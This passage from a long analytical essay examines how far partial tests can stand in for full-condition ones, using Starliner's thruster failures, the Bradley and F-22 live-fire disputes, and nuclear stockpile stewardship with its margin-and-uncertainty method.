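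The data were also poor. New Space Economy reports that the computers could command pulses as short as five thousandths of a second, but the spacecraft recorded thruster pressure much less often, so the records missed many short pulses and distorted others. A low reading could mean a weak thruster or a bad sensor, and by this account the engineers wrongly blamed the sensors. SpaceQ also lists better sampling among the lessons. The two flights tested the thrusters under more realistic conditions than any ground test, but the engineers could not measure the fault properly and misdiagnosed it, as happened with the Mark 14 in combat.

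### Reproducing the fault at White Sands

While Starliner was docked in the summer of 2024, engineers took a thruster built for a later Starliner to NASA's White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico. They fired it more than 1,000 times in a sequence that ran from launch to docking, according to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024). NASA says they also ran harsher cases and the firings needed for the trip home, then took the thruster apart. The Teflon in the poppet had changed shape. According to New Space Economy, this result confirmed that the poppet was a main contributor to the loss of thrust.

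This was still a surrogate test of a single thruster on the ground. But a thruster tested apart from the spacecraft could evidently show the fault once engineers fired it as it had been fired in flight. They had finished the firings by 18 July, about six weeks after the launch. Unlike the people who planned the original tests, they knew from the flight which sequence to run.

The test did not settle whether Starliner could bring its crew home. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, said at the time that his team couldn't prove with certainty that they had reproduced on the ground what was happening in orbit. The Space Review reported him saying that the thrusters had had trouble at different temperatures and after different numbers of pulses. The White Sands test had shown a way the thrusters could fail. To predict how they would behave on the way home, NASA needed evidence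 connecting the ground test to the flight, such as a model that matched data from both, and it had no such model.

People at NASA and Boeing argued fiercely about what to do. The Space Review found that some of them felt NASA had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The evidence was so incomplete that the decision depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. The safe landing in September doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because it was only one landing and the crew module ended it with no spare thruster on one axis.

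### The "test like you fly" procedure

Aerospace engineers have a rule, "test like you fly", for preventing this sort of failure. Ideally, a team gives the flight hardware a full-condition test, using the flight software and procedures. Nobody can do this for a whole mission, so the rule has become a procedure for dealing with the differences. Gill and colleagues propose a version for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. It has five steps:

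1. Engineers compare each planned test with the flight. They look at the hardware and software, at the operations, and at physical details such as delays and electrical noise.
2. They write down each difference as an "exception".
3. They judge whether the exception could affect the crew's safety or the mission, and look for other ways to reduce the risk.
4. They take the remaining risk to the programme's managers, who either accept it or ask for a better test.
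5. They record everything in one database, so that managers can see all the exceptions together before they approve a launch.

The procedure also gives each test a set of grades. Hardware gets an A if the team connected real flight units to each other before launch, a B if it connected a flight unit to a high-fidelity emulator (an accurate imitation), and a D if it used ordinary commercial emulators on both sides. Operations and physical details get an A if the test covers all of them, a B if it covers some and a C if it covers none.

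Grading hardware and conditions separately helps, because a thruster test could get the top grade for hardware while leaving out most of the heat. But a B for covering "some" of the conditions could mean the test was almost complete or almost useless. The assessment therefore depends mostly on the third step, where engineers have to imagine what a difference between the test and flight might do. An engineer who had never seen a hot poppet deform might reasonably have expected a thruster to lose a little performance, not to shut down along with four others.

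Gill and colleagues devised this procedure only later, but Starliner's managers had in effect completed its first two steps. They knew that the thrusters could get hotter in flight than in the tests, but they misjudged the danger and accepted it. Recording the decision on a form and in a database would have made it easier to find, but not necessarily better. Gill and colleagues warn that approving exceptions does nothing to reduce the risk, and that managers can get used to approving them.

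Gill and colleagues also want engineers to start the assessment while they are still planning the tests, because programmes often accept such gaps near the end, when little time or money remains. Starliner's planned launch was less than six months away for 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, according to The Space Review. On that schedule, a new series of thruster tests would almost always have looked like a reason for another delay.

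### Parts that first meet in space

The problem is harder for Artemis. From its third mission on, spacecraft from different builders will connect for the first time after launch, so nobody can find a mismatch at the launch site. The Space Station's managers, who had faced this too, first planned to ship each module to the launch site and fly it after a brief check. As the connections grew more complicated, they decided to join modules on the ground and test them.

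Experience supports such tests. For the first Artemis mission, NASA linked accurate laboratory copies of the rocket, the capsule and the ground systems, but engineers still found many problems only when they brought the real equipment together at the Kennedy Space Center. Before the first Space Shuttle flight, engineers fired single engines 575 times. They also fired three engines together 18 times, in a real tail section fed by a flight-like fuel tank. These 18 firings revealed at least four significant faults, which Gill and colleagues think could have destroyed the first shuttle. However, the remedies included better inspection of the nozzle's joints and tighter control of welding material, which seem to address flaws in single engines. The combined firings may therefore have helped partly because they were extra tests in which ordinary defects could appear.

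Where engineers can't reproduce a condition on the ground, they have several partial substitutes:

- If one of two spacecraft isn't available, they can connect the other to an emulator. Special cables can check that power and data reach the right pins before the two ever dock.
- Two complete spacecraft can't practically dock under Earth's gravity. Engineers can mount just the docking mechanisms upright in a rig, which reduces the effect of gravity, and use the measured forces to correct a computer model of the whole manoeuvre.
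- Astronauts can practise moonwalks in a harness that carries part of their weight, or in a pool. The harness restricts some movements, and the water slows them all down too much. A problem that appears in both is less likely to come from the equipment.
- Air flow and pressure between joined spacecraft will probably have to rely on calculation.

All this takes a lot of time. The finished Artemis hardware may be available for joint tests only in the last few months before a launch, and any test at that stage could damage it. No team can run the software through every combination of conditions. Programmers also keep changing it after the last big test, so someone has to check whether the earlier results still apply after each change.

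Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that spacecraft have rarely failed for lack of testing under several harsh conditions at once, which is a serious argument against requiring too much of it. They attribute this record to robust designs, careful tests of single components, and missions short enough that bad combinations seldom arise. Starliner is an exception, but finding its fault would not necessarily have required testing the whole spacecraft. Gill and colleagues note that tests under combined conditions are easiest and most effective on individual components. A thruster, for example, could be fired on a heated test stand in a realistic sequence, without pauses for cooling.

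Their claim that any test is cheaper than a later failure can't be true of every test, since a programme pays even for those that find no fault. It is more plausible for Starliner's thrusters, given how quickly White Sands reproduced the deformed seal. NASA now expects to pay about $359 million to fix the spacecraft and certify a new rocket to carry it, according to WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026).

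### Testing the repairs in orbit

Boeing has changed Starliner's service module to keep the thrusters cooler, and NASA and Boeing will test this part of the repair in orbit on Starliner-1, an uncrewed flight to the station. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the spacecraft is fully assembled and due to launch in January 2027. The flight will test the thrusters in real sunlight, with the real firing sequence and neighbouring engines, without risking a crew if the thrusters fail again.

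Starliner-1 will not test the whole repair, because NASA and Boeing have also decided to redesign the thruster valve and will finish that work only after the flight. Astronauts are due to fly with the new valves in about mid-2028, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*. Unless NASA adds another uncrewed flight, the redesigned valve will first operate in orbit with a crew aboard. Evidence that it can withstand the heat will have to come from ground tests combined with the temperatures recorded on Starliner-1.

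## Live-fire tests of armoured vehicles and aircraft

In a full-condition test of an armoured vehicle, testers fire an anti-tank weapon at it while it is loaded with fuel and ammunition. This may leave little to examine, unlike the ground tests at White Sands, after which engineers could still take the Starliner thruster apart. In the 1980s the US Army and a Pentagon official fought over whether to test the Bradley, a new infantry carrier, this way. Congress then required such tests by law but allowed the Pentagon to waive them.

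A *live-fire test* means shooting at a target to measure the damage. *Live Fire Testing* (1987), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, classifies these tests by whether the target is complete or only a component, and whether it is loaded with fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid or inert (without them). A full-up test uses a target that is both complete and loaded.

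Even a full-up test measures only *vulnerability*, the chance that a hit will kill the target. In GAO's example, the enemy has a 40 percent chance of engaging the target, a 70 percent chance of then hitting it, and a 50 percent chance of killing it with that hit. The overall chance of a kill is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 14 percent. Live-fire tests address only the 50 percent figure, but designers can also protect a crew by making the vehicle harder to find or hit.

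### Burton and the Ballistic Research Laboratory

The last large series of American live-fire tests on armoured vehicles ended in the late 1950s. After that, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory assessed vulnerability mainly with computer models. In 1984 the Pentagon started a joint live-fire programme for vehicles and aircraft already in service, and James Burton, an Air Force colonel, managed it for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Army withdrew the Bradley from the joint programme to run its own tests, but Burton's office still monitored them.

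Burton wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at complete, loaded Bradleys. GAO sets out the views of the programme's former manager at length, without naming him. Fuel and ammunition are generally the main causes of casualties and lost vehicles, so a test without them leaves out the main danger. They also interact with other parts in ways that separate component tests can't show. Burton distrusted the models and the shots that testers chose using them. He wanted to draw the shots at random from records of combat hits, which would allow unexpected results and prevent testers from avoiding the weak points, deliberately or not.

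He even objected to the usual practice of fixing a warhead to the armour and detonating it there. He said that in the first Bradley tests, missiles fired from a distance had done extra damage, partly because the body of the missile followed the explosion into the vehicle. The Army later compared the two methods and found no consistent difference, but some of its comparisons used only three shots and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

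The Ballistic Research Laboratory argued that the Army could not learn what it needed to know from any affordable number of full-up tests. Weapons, angles and points of impact combine in too many ways, and the Army also has to assess vehicles that nobody has built yet. Only a model can cover all these cases, so the laboratory wanted tests mainly to supply the model with data and correct it. Component tests suit this purpose because testers can afford many of them. Inert vehicles suit it too, because the team can check after each shot which parts still work, repair the damage and shoot again. A loaded vehicle that blows up destroys most of the evidence and many of the instruments. Critics of full-up testing said the Army would be sacrificing a vehicle for one data point. GAO thought this somewhat extreme, since a loaded vehicle often survives a shot and then yields much the same detailed record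 as an inert one.

The laboratory's model follows a *shotline*, the path of a weapon through the target, to estimate what the weapon will penetrate and which components it will hit. It then combines the chances that each hit will kill the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shot passes through an aircraft's fuel tank and engine, and that separate tests give each hit a 10 percent chance of bringing the aircraft down. If the two dangers are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. But GAO describes how they can interact. Fuel leaks from the tank into the engine's air inlet, the engine ignites it, and the flame travels back to the tank. The aircraft burns even though the engine recovers. The true chance of losing the aircraft could therefore be far above 19 percent, and testing each component separately would not show this.

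The laboratory had also worked this way for two decades without full-scale tests to check its predictions. Its main model for armoured vehicles relied heavily on 1950s tests in which 68 warheads were detonated against old tanks. Analysts had used the data to draw a curve relating the damage to a tank's mobility and firepower to the size of the hole inside its armour. The System Planning Corporation later found that the data showed very little trend without the largest warheads. This was a good reason to distrust the laboratory's model, though it doesn't refute the case for using a model.

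### What the Army's first tests showed

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the first phase of tests did not realistically show the Bradley's vulnerability or likely casualties. The Army had gathered too little information, and its report left out expected casualties and catastrophic kills, meaning hits that destroy the vehicle. The Army had also set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable.

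Another accusation, that the Army filled the Bradley's fuel tanks with water, is harder to judge. Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, and the film based on it made the charge famous, but GAO's summary of its findings does not mention water. A tank of water can't show whether fuel would burn, so a report that used such shots to judge the risk of fire would be badly misleading. But water can be a legitimate substitute in tests of structural damage. The Air Force later planned such a test for the F-22, in which it would fire an explosive shell into a water-filled section of a fuel tank. If the charge against the Army is true, its seriousness depends largely on what the Army claimed to have learned from those shots.

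The other accusation is that the Army chose its aim points to protect the vehicle. According to GAO, the Pentagon official who monitored the tests said the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. GAO's 1987 review describes some of the same shots as ones the laboratory had chosen to explore areas of uncertainty. Both descriptions could be accurate. If an engineer is already sure that a hit on the ammunition will destroy the vehicle, firing that shot looks like a waste, but leaving it out makes the vehicle's results look much better than they would be in combat.

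The engineers' certainty was also partly misplaced. As expected, hits on the explosives or propellant in stored ammunition were the worst threat to the Bradley and its crew, but according to GAO, only the live-fire tests showed that crews could survive some of these hits. The tests also showed that the automatic fire extinguishers discharged without a fire on 45 percent of the shots into the space they protected.

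GAO agreed with Burton only in part. It concluded that the first phase had given some insight into the Bradley's vulnerability, but that a proper assessment also needed data from the Army's models. It recommended that the Pentagon combine live-fire results with models in its report on the second phase, and the Pentagon did so.

### Choosing where to shoot

In April 1986 a disagreement over how to select shots halted the second phase. The Army had proposed to draw an ellipse around the apparent centre of the vehicle and let the test director pick points inside it. The size of the ellipse depended on how widely the weapon's shots scattered on a test range. Army analysts said that 68 percent of shots aimed at the centre would land in the ellipse, but that is the share of a normal distribution within one standard deviation of the mean in one dimension. Shots scatter vertically and horizontally,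 so the share is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 percent.

Burton's office pointed out the error, and added that only 29 percent of the hits by one type of rocket-propelled grenade in combat had fallen within the ellipse. In combat, targets move and hide behind terrain, and the gunners are under fire themselves. The Army's procedure would therefore have put too many shots in the middle of the vehicle, and moving less vulnerable components to the middle of the Bradley was already controversial. GAO found no evidence that the Army intended a bias, but thought the procedure would probably have produced one.

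Combat records are biased too, because they leave out vehicles and aircraft that nobody recovered. During the Second World War, the US Eighth Air Force recorded where bullets and shell fragments had struck the B-17 bombers that returned. Bombers hit in other places had not come back, so the places without holes were the vulnerable ones. GAO still considered random selection from combat records a reasonable safeguard against the testers' own biases. If testers doubted the records, they could give every part of the target an equal chance of being selected.

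The underlying conflict was between choosing shots efficiently and choosing them without bias. An engineer who knows the vehicle well can aim the few available shots where the results are most uncertain. Random shots will sometimes duplicate one another or destroy a vehicle only to confirm an expected result. But nobody can accuse the testers of choosing them to get a particular answer, and a large enough sample would represent the vehicle as a whole.

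The Board on Army Science and Technology worked out a compromise for the Bradley. Testers would pick the direction of attack and the distance from the vehicle's centre at random, discard near duplicates, and use only shots that passed through the crew compartment. They could count a shot as a catastrophic kill without firing it if the outcome was clear in advance. This saved vehicles, but it replaced testing with prediction for the kind of shot that had produced a surprise in the first phase. Limiting the shots to the crew compartment also left out any danger to the crew that started elsewhere in the vehicle.

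The two sides disagreed about how to choose shots because one wanted data to improve a model and the other wanted to find unexpected weaknesses. GAO suggested choosing some shots by judgment and others at random, but doubted that a technical solution could end the dispute.

### Small samples and judged probabilities

Neither method of choosing shots could make up for the small number of shots. If five of ten shots kill the target, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true kill probability runs from 19 to 81 percent. Most tests in the joint programme had considerably fewer than ten shots for each condition. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found the same problem in the Army's plan for the second phase, which included too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to produce statistically significant results.

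The second phase included a comparison of 12 matched pairs of shots, one at a standard Bradley and one at a better-protected version. GAO calculated that the better-protected version would have to do better in ten of the 12 pairs for the difference to be statistically significant. If it really was better in three shots out of four, it would reach that threshold only about four times in ten, so the Army would more often than not fail to confirm a large improvement. The statistical test also requires a random sample, but four of the pairs repeated shots that the laboratory had deliberately chosen for the first phase.

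Most of the kill probabilities in the models were engineers' estimates rather than measured frequencies. The engineers combined a little test data with combat records, model results and their own judgment, and commonly assigned a probability on the basis of a single shot. As far as GAO could determine, nobody had checked whether different engineers would assign the same figure. The figures were then used in war games and in decisions about the size of forces, and the people using them often didn't know how subjective they were.

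Casualties were especially hard to estimate. Testers usually put plywood mannequins in the crew's seats, and the assessors struggled to agree on what damage to a mannequin would mean for a person. Splintered plywood can show the effect of flying metal, but not injuries from pressure or flash. Burton's side cared most about casualties, and a full-up test was clearly the best way to reproduce what caused them, but assessors still had to infer much of the harm to people.

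Making the test more realistic could introduce new errors too. The Army also compared the Bradley with another vehicle, which GAO could not name in the public version of its report. The surrogate ammunition stored in the other vehicle may have reacted more violently than real ammunition, which would have made the Bradley look better. The Army's report to Congress did not mention this.

Despite these faults, GAO concluded that only live-fire tests let people directly see the damage from a realistic hit. It estimated that the Bradley tests had cost $30 million to $35 million by December 1986, well under 0.5 percent of the cost of buying the vehicles. It also proposed checking whether results from cheaper, less realistic tests carried over to realistic conditions, which would have provided evidence that both sides lacked.

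The advocacy group POGO, in *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, credits Burton's tests with forcing the Army to improve the Bradley's armour and fire protection, and with saving lives. The first claim is plausible, given how badly the original vehicle did. Nobody can count the lives saved without knowing how many hits the unimproved vehicle would have taken in later wars and what harm those hits would have done.

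### The live-fire law

Congress passed the live-fire law in October 1986, before the dispute was over. It is now section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It covers major vehicles, weapon platforms and conventional weapon systems with features meant to protect their users in combat. Before production goes beyond an initial low rate, the Pentagon must test how well such a system survives. It must also report the results to Congress. For large munitions and missile programmes, it must similarly test how lethal the weapons are. Both requirements also apply to upgrades that would significantly change survivability or lethality.

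The test consists of firing at a vehicle or aircraft "configured for combat" with weapons it is likely to face, or weapons of similar capability. The law defines "configured for combat" as carrying all the flammable and explosive materials that would normally be on board. Testers must give the most weight to likely casualties and start early enough for designers to correct any fault before full production. The programme developing the system pays for the test. The law settled the argument about loaded vehicles but left the one about aim points open, because it sets no number of shots and no method of choosing them.

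The Secretary of Defense can waive the test by certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The Secretary normally has to certify this before the system enters full development, and must include a report on how the Pentagon will evaluate the system instead. Since 1994 the law has described an alternative for vehicles and aircraft, which combines live fire at components and larger assemblies with design analysis, modelling and combat data. The Ballistic Research Laboratory's approach therefore became legal, but only as an exception that the Pentagon had to justify.

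The timing rule is hard to satisfy. A complete system that represents the final version doesn't exist until production begins, and by then most of the design is settled. If a test shows that an aircraft's wing is too vulnerable, changing it would alter the stresses on the fuselage and add weight. Officials in the joint programme told GAO that full-up tests of finished systems would mainly help designers of the next ones. Component tests can come early enough to change a design, which is a strong argument for starting with them, even if a full-up test follows at the end.

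The National Academies' *Live Fire Test Programs of the Three Services* describes the plans that the armed services presented to a committee of outside experts in 1991. None of the services had requested a waiver for an aircraft, because they believed that less than a full-up test satisfied the law and that a waiver would carry a stigma. Senior Army officials supported a limited number of full-up tests, but the Army would finish testing its Comanche helicopter only after ordering 72, about 15 percent of the planned total. The committee thought the Navy did not intend to give any aircraft a full-up test before full production. The Air Force said that testing components and assemblies was generally sufficient and more desirable than testing complete aircraft.

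### The F-22 study

The F-22, a stealthy Air Force fighter, entered full development in 1991 without a waiver. In 1993 the Pentagon asked Congress to change the law to allow one retroactively. Congress ordered a study from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The council's committee began work in December 1994.

The committee described four levels of realism: mock-ups, real components and large assemblies, a complete but unloaded aircraft, and a complete aircraft with fuel and weapons. A test at the highest level, called a full-up test, would cost about $250 million more than the planned programme. This was less than half of one percent of the F-22's total cost, about the same share as for the Bradley, so some people argued that the price should not decide the matter. The committee noted that the Pentagon would need new money or cuts elsewhere in the programme,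 but it thought the balance of benefits and costs mattered more than affordability. Even if somebody provided another $250 million for assessing the F-22's vulnerability, the committee would not support spending it on a full-up test.

The main reason was that the test would reveal little. Testers would have to shoot at the aircraft on the ground, and even the most realistic ground test does not adequately reproduce flight. A weapon could strike the aircraft in practically endless ways, and testers could try only a few, so they could learn little about the true loss rate from a handful of shots without a loss. Most of the experts the committee met thought component and assembly tests were much more likely to provide useful information. The Air Force also expected the F-22 to avoid most attacks through stealth, speed and manoeuvre, so it would seldom be hit in its main role.

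The National Research Council committee therefore advised Congress to permit the waiver, on condition that the Air Force carry out thorough tests that built up from components to large assemblies. It also found gaps in the existing plan:

- The Air Force had planned no live-fire tests of direct hits on some important structural parts near the tail.
- The vulnerability specifications left out the weapons on board.
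- The analysis did not properly account for how easily the hydraulic and cooling fluids could burn.
- When the fuel tanks were more than 60 percent full, a puncture could send fuel into an engine. The committee wanted the Air Force to warn the people who would fly the aircraft.

These gaps support the committee's advice because the committee could identify them without destroying an aircraft, and it mostly proposed specific tests or analyses to close them. A full-up test would have exposed the weakness near the tail only if a shot happened to hit that area.

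The argument for testing a whole aircraft was that the test could reveal a fault nobody had thought to look for. The committee was not persuaded, but it acknowledged that nobody had a mature method for weighing the benefits of such tests against their costs. Its conclusion that the benefits were low was therefore a judgment, much like the kill probabilities that GAO had criticised.

Experience suggests that a partial test can also produce surprises if it includes the right conditions. The Air Force had introduced a new hydraulic fluid that was less flammable than the old one in the laboratory. When testers fired at targets containing the fluids, with air flowing over them as in flight, the results suggested that the new fluid was more flammable. The joint programme had scheduled no full-up firings at complete aircraft before 1989, so this discovery must have come from a less complete test.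 This suggests that the $250 million test was not the only way to find such a problem, though it doesn't show that testing assemblies would reveal every one.

The committee also recommended testing large assemblies from production aircraft as soon as they became available, although this would probably be too late to change the first version of the F-22. It took the idea from the Navy, which was doing this with its F-18 fighter. The Navy's team did not expect surprises, but argued that it always learned something and needed to maintain its testing skills. According to Defense and the National Interest, the Pentagon approved an alternative plan, granted the waiver and notified Congress in August 1997.

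### The test office in 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees live-fire tests for the Secretary of Defense. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office checks their plans and independently assesses the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, saying a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a reduction from 94 staff to 46, including 30 civilians.

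Former officials told Defense One that the second opinions of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office might get worse but that safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). GAO (2026) was more worried, finding that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight and that halting a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes the same audit as finding that authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 and that the number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The drop in positions is bigger than in the press reports, probably because the audit counted unfilled posts. Staff shortages may not explain all of the fall in programmes, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) refers to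 several factors.

The live-fire requirement still applied in 2026, but some of the office's staff feared that the armed services could avoid it by using a faster route for buying weapons, the *middle tier of acquisition*. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such projects were on the oversight list. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee them.

In its defence law for 2026, Congress had told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. As of June the office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload. By the end of July the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. In the August letter published by Senator Warren's office, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and provide its plan for testing the programmes it had dropped from the list.

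## Nuclear warheads assessed without explosive tests

Unlike the live-fire law, which requires a full-up test unless a waiver is granted, the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires the Energy Department to keep the nuclear arsenal safe and reliable without underground explosive tests. The last American test explosion took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992, so nobody has tested any warhead part made since then in a nuclear explosion.

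### Why the explosions stopped

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). A hundred of them took place in the open air in Nevada. In 1990 Congress began compensating people whose health the tests may have damaged, and the Energy Department is still cleaning up the site.

A 1963 treaty ended American tests in the atmosphere, and in 1992 Congress passed a temporary moratorium on underground tests. The law would have banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date, and several have. Successive presidents have therefore continued the moratorium as a policy, which a president could end. The United States also signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. The United States says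 it follows the treaty's "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, the kind a nuclear explosion needs.

Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced explosive testing, dates from 1993. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, runs it with the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. NNSA requested $4.57 billion for the research and engineering behind it for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

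### What the substitutes measure

A warhead has non-nuclear components, which arm and fire it, and a nuclear explosive package. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) explains why engineers can't assess the package one part at a time, as they might a thruster. Its parts depend heavily on one another, small changes can have disproportionate effects, and everything happens in a very short time at extreme temperatures and pressures. Some of it cannot be tested at all outside a nuclear explosion. The laboratories therefore combine five kinds of partial evidence:

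- They test the non-nuclear components directly and often. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, told senators in May 2026 that the agency runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. Tests of the arming and firing parts give no direct evidence about the nuclear package.
- In *subcritical experiments*, they use conventional explosives to shock nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments show how the material behaves under shock, but leave out the nuclear explosion itself. The United States had done 34 by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.
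- At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, they use lasers to make a tiny amount of fuel undergo fusion, the joining of light atoms that adds to the energy of most nuclear weapons. GAO wrote that such experiments approach the temperatures and pressures in a weapon but do not equal them, so scientists have to extrapolate.
- They inspect warheads from the stockpile for signs of ageing. This is the only one of the five that examines the actual articles in service, but an inspector who finds a changed part still has to work out whether the warhead would explode properly.
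- They use computer models to predict how the whole package would perform, and check the models against experiments and the old explosive tests. The result depends on how well the models represent the physics.

The old tests produced less useful data than their number suggests. GAO found that designers had mainly wanted broad indicators, such as the size of the explosion, and often had not measured the underlying physics. *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, also says that a test could show whether a system worked but little about why. The early valve tests at Duke Power had the same weakness.

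The warheads have also changed since those tests. Most had a design life of about 20 years, and by 2006 many were close to 30. Ageing is not always gradual. Replacing a worn part can also change a warhead, because each weapon was essentially handmade and the government had dismantled some of the original production lines. The Navy had a similar problem with the Mark 14's exercise head.

Congress requested an outside review of the laboratories' methods, which the National Academies published in 2009. One chapter, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, says the models left out some physical effects and represented others only crudely. Even the best computers of the time couldn't run the most detailed physics at a fine enough resolution for the results to converge. To make up for missing knowledge, scientists adjusted four numbers in the models, called knobs, until the results matched important features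 of the old tests. The reviewers thought these knobs represented the largest gap in the scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

A model adjusted in this way will match the tests used to adjust it. If two errors cancel each other in those tests, the match looks like evidence that the model is right, much as Newport's depth recorder agreed with the torpedo's faulty depth control. The errors may no longer cancel once a part has aged or been replaced. The reviewers found no clear way, without relying heavily on experts, to judge how close a new case was to the tests already done or how large the model's error would be in that case.

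### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a common way to combine this evidence, called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). Experts first list the steps that must go right for the warhead to work. GAO compares this to listing the steps in a petrol engine, such as valves opening, plugs sparking and fuel igniting. For each step, the experts choose a measurable quantity and estimate how much of it the step needs.

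The calculation for one step uses two best estimates. *V* is the performance expected at the low end of the warhead's normal range, and *T* is the threshold below which the step fails. The margin is the distance between them:

**M = V − T**

Both estimates could be wrong. *U₁* is how far the real performance might fall below *V*, and *U₂* is how far the real threshold might lie above *T*. In the simplest version, the total uncertainty is their sum:

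**U = U₁ + U₂**

In an invented example, a step needs 100 units of something and the experts expect it to get at least 130. The real performance might be up to 8 units lower than they think, and the real threshold up to 7 units higher. The margin (M) is 30 and the uncertainty (U) is 15, so M/U is 2. In the worst case the experts consider credible, the step gets 122 units and needs 107, so it works with 15 to spare.

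Now suppose that ageing costs one unit of performance a year.

| Condition | V | T | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 130 | 100 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| After 10 years | 120 | 100 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| After 10 years, if the uncertainty has also grown | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the worst credible performance only just meets the worst credible threshold. The laboratory could replace the ageing part to raise the margin, or run experiments to reduce the uncertainty. The reviewers thought the ratio was most useful for this kind of tracking over time, but it is less convincing as proof that a warhead works.

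Critics mainly object that *U* can include only the errors somebody has thought of. If an unnoticed effect removes 35 units at this step, a new warhead with a ratio of 2 delivers 95 units and fails. The review itself listed "unknown unknowns" among the serious problems in estimating uncertainty. It also pointed out that an uncertainty may have no firm upper limit, so the worst credible case may not be the worst possible one.

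The laboratories replied that they wanted the ratio to be well above 1, so that the spare margin could absorb some of what their estimates had missed. In the example, a new warhead could lose up to 30 units to an unknown effect, if the estimates of *V* and *T* were otherwise right. This is a reasonable answer for moderate errors in a listed step, but it doesn't help with steps missing from the list, which the reviewers found incomplete.

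The reply also depends on what "well above 1" means. The laboratories' 2003 paper on the method said that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty, but GAO found that the paper never defined the word. In 2009 the laboratories had no common rule on whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the real threshold has a 16 percent chance of lying above *T + U₂* if *U₂* is one standard deviation, and about a 2 percent chance if it is two.

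GAO also found that Los Alamos and Livermore were calculating and combining uncertainties differently. In the example, adding the uncertainties of 8 and 7 gives 15 and a ratio of 2. Statisticians often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 10.6. This change in method alone raises the ratio to 2.8, without any new information about the warhead.

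A single ratio can also hide what kind of failure is likely. The reviewers describe two imaginary arsenals. In one, manufacturing varies, and a tenth of the warheads will fail. In the other, the warheads are practically identical, and there is a 10 percent chance that a gap in scientific knowledge makes them all fail. Sending two warheads instead of one raises the chance of at least one working from 90 to 99 percent in the first arsenal, but leaves it at 90 percent in the second. Inspecting more warheads would help find a manufacturing fault, but might not reveal a mistake about the physics that affects every warhead.

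The National Research Council's review committee still called the method sound and valuable, and wanted the laboratories to use it more. It insisted that the ratios could not replace the judgment of experienced designers. Relying on that judgment is difficult, however, because designers used to learn it partly from explosive tests, and those who took part in them are retiring.

### Frigate Bird and the faults of the testing years

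Even an underground test showed only whether the warhead exploded, and left out the launch, the flight and the return through the atmosphere. The United States tested the full sequence, from launch to explosion, with a strategic missile only once, in a shot called Frigate Bird.

On 6 May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile from under the Pacific, about 1,500 nautical miles from Christmas Island. According to Perriman's *Frigate Bird* (2021), the warhead travelled about 1,020 nautical miles towards the island and exploded in the air. The Navy wanted to see whether a regular crew could fire the system in warlike conditions. FAS's *SSBN-608 Ethan Allen-Class FBM Submarines* calls it the only complete proof test of an American strategic missile. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has since prohibited such tests.

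The shot was valuable because it tested the connections between crew, submarine, missile and warhead, which separate tests could have missed. But it was weak evidence of reliability, as was the sinking of the submarine L-8 in 1926.

During the 1960s, inspectors found that a mechanical safety device in Polaris warheads could stick as it aged, and that many of the warheads might not have exploded. One successful shot with a newer warhead could not have revealed a fault that developed with age. Inspectors also found chemical explosive deteriorating in the warheads of Poseidon, the missile that followed Polaris. Inspection was enough to find this fault, but after rebuilding the warheads with a different explosive, designers still used a nuclear test to check the repair.

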